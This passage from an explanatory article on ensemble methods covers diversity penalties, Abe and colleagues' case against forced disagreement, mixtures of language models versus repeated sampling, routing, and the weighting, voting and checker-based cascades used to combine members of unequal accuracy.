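where ∇gᵢ is member i's gradient, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the second sum covers all pairs of members at all training examples. If two members respond only to the background, their gradients might both be (1, 0), and the product is 1. If one responds only to the object's shape, its gradient is (0, 1) and the product is 0.

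To test this, Teney and colleagues made collages of four small images, each enough to identify the class. They measured how well the best of 32 members could predict the class from each image alone.

| Training | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 random seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 members with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
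| Only that image informative in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Without the penalty, all 32 networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance on the other images. The last row shows roughly the best this type of network could do.

The gains on more realistic images were smaller. On recognising activities in unfamiliar places, the best member improved from 64.9 to 67.1 per cent. Teney and colleagues used the test labels to find that member. In practice, choosing a member requires other outside information, such as a few labelled examples from the new setting.

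Teney and colleagues also state that changing the architecture doesn't affect the preference for simple features. Their comparisons don't test this, and the reversal between the fully connected network and the ResNet-18 suggests that architecture can affect which cue a network learns.

On the realistic images, the members share a feature extractor, which limits them just as the shared trunk limited the robot predictors. D-BAT avoids this by training separate networks, which takes more compute.

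### The case against diversity for its own sake

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) ran two large experiments, one in which they forced ensemble members to disagree and another in which they combined independently trained networks.

The first experiment covered 574 ensembles, trained with four kinds of penalty or reward for disagreement. Encouraging disagreement improved 73 per cent of the ensembles of small networks. Among ensembles of large networks, it made 61 per cent worse and had no significant effect on another 29 per cent. On ImageNet, the strongest encouragement lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 70.2 per cent. Discouraging disagreement did not harm most ensembles of large networks.

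Large networks are usually confident and correct, so rewarding disagreement mostly disturbs answers that were already right. If four members each give the right class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's cross-entropy is 0.01. If one drops to 0.5, the average falls to 0.87 and the cross-entropy rises to 0.14. Small networks make more mistakes that disagreement can correct. Ensembles that predict quantities can also benefit from rewarding disagreement, even when their members are large, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

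The second experiment used 304 networks to build 1,477 ensembles with mixed architectures and 25 with a single architecture. Each ensemble had four members of similar quality. When average member quality was equal, the mixed ensembles generally did slightly better. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which disagreed very little. Replacing weak members with strong ones helped much more than mixing architectures.

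Supporters of structural diversity can reply that rewarding members for disagreeing is different from changing their assumptions. A reward for disagreement on the training data gives the members no new information and can push them away from correct answers. A member with a different architecture or dataset is still trained for accuracy, and any disagreement is a by-product. DivDis and D-BAT fall between these approaches because they reward disagreement only on new, unlabelled inputs.

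The second experiment partly supports this reply, since mixing architectures did not cause the harm seen in the first, but it does not support claims of a large benefit. The ImageNet comparison is limited because it included only three single-architecture ensembles. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of separately collected data, and average scores can hide improvements on a small blind spot. For ordinary accuracy, Abe and colleagues make a good case for choosing strong members first and using diversity to decide between members of similar strength.

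### Several language models or one model sampled repeatedly

The same choice arises with language models. In a mixture of agents, several models answer a question and another model combines their answers. Self-MoA instead takes several answers from the best single model. Chen reports that Wenzhe Li and colleagues (2025) found that Self-MoA often beats a mixture of different models. They attributed this to a trade-off between quality and diversity, with mixing helping only if the models are about equally good.

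Chen's own results fit that explanation. He compared the majority vote of each of the 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models with the trio's best member. On average, the vote was less accurate by 10 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and by 2 points on an easier mix of questions, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones.

When Chen limited the pool to six models of more similar accuracy, a mix of three beat three answers from the best one by the 2.7 points reported earlier. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. On competition mathematics, where errors correlated at 0.59 between different models, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Chen considers the benefit supported in one setting but not yet established. These comparisons used votes, so they don't show how well a model would combine the written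 answers.

Routing avoids outvoting by sending each question to one model. On the easier mix, the best model was right on 92.3 per cent of questions, and a perfect router would have reached 96.7 per cent, the ceiling 1 − β for that pool. Chen tried four routers:

- A simple statistical model based on the words in the question captured 9 per cent of the available gain, with an interval from −67 to 50 per cent.
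- A stronger model that predicted whether each language model would be right did slightly worse than always using the best one.
- A model that tried to name the best language model directly lost more accuracy than a perfect router could have gained.
- GPT-5-mini, given a description of every model's strengths, sent every question to the same best model and gained nothing.

Chen concludes that a question contains little information about which model will answer it correctly. But the experiment was too small to show this in general. The perfect router's advantage came from only about 21 of 480 questions, so the trained routers had few useful examples to learn from. Chen also did not train routers for the larger pool of 67 models.

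### Combining members of unequal quality

Equal weights are a sensible default when members are similarly accurate, because they don't have to be estimated. If accuracy differs between members, a member that would improve the ensemble under suitable weights can make it worse under equal weights.

For averages under squared error, the earlier condition was that a weaker predictor deserves some weight when C, the mean product of the two errors, is less than the better predictor's error B. Writing A for the weaker predictor's error and r for C/√(AB), the condition becomes

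r < √(B/A).

If the errors average zero, r is their correlation. Suppose the weaker member's typical error is twice as large, so that A = 4 and B = 1. It can help only if r is below 0.5. With r = 0.25, C is 0.5 and the best weight for the weaker member is

(B − C)/(A + B − 2C) = 0.5/4 = 0.125.

This lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.94. Equal weights would raise it to 1.5.

Stacking learns from data how much weight to give each member. The builder trains each member on part of the labelled data, collects its predictions for the rest, and repeats this with different splits until every example has a prediction from a version of each member that did not train on it. A second model then learns how to combine these predictions. If it learned from predictions on the members' own training examples, it would give too much weight to members that had memorised those examples.

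Stacking can still learn the wrong weights if the held-out examples contain the same misleading cue that the members rely on. If nearly all the held-out cars are on highways, a member that detects highways instead of cars looks accurate and receives a large weight. The held-out set needs enough cars in fields to reveal the problem.

A majority vote also requires weaker members to reach a certain standard. Suppose the best member has accuracy a and two others have accuracy p, with two possible answers and independent errors. The vote beats the best member only if

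[p/(1 − p)]² > a/(1 − a).

When two weaker models join a 90 per cent accurate model in a majority vote, and all three make independent errors, each weaker model must be more than 75 per cent accurate for the ensemble to beat the strong model alone. Two models at 80 per cent raise accuracy to 92.8 per cent, while two at 70 per cent lower it to 86.8 per cent. If the weaker two are near copies of each other, they agree on almost every case and so decide almost every vote, which makes the ensemble only about as accurate as they are.

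An ensemble can make use of much weaker members if a checker selects among their answers. Unlike a router, which receives only the question, a checker also receives the answer, and checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing one. Suppose a strong member is right on 80 per cent of questions, and a weaker one is right on 60 per cent of those and half of the rest, or 58 per cent overall. The ensemble uses the strong member's answer unless the checker rejects it, in which case it uses the weaker member's.

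| Checker | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Good | 90% | 5% | 87.4% |
| Poor | 50% | 30% | 75.4% |

Switching to the weaker member improves accuracy when the strong member is wrong and the weaker one is right, and reduces it in the opposite case. In this example, switching helps only if the checker rejects wrong answers at more than 3.2 times the rate at which it rejects right ones.

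Chen tested a cascade, a related system that aims to save money. GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the system passed the question to the more expensive Claude Opus 4.8 when the answers disagreed too much. On held-out questions, the cascade was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than passing on the same number of questions at random. In a separate test, Chen added noise to the measure of agreement until it was barely better than chance at identifying errors, and the cascade's advantage fell from 12.1 to 1.2 points.
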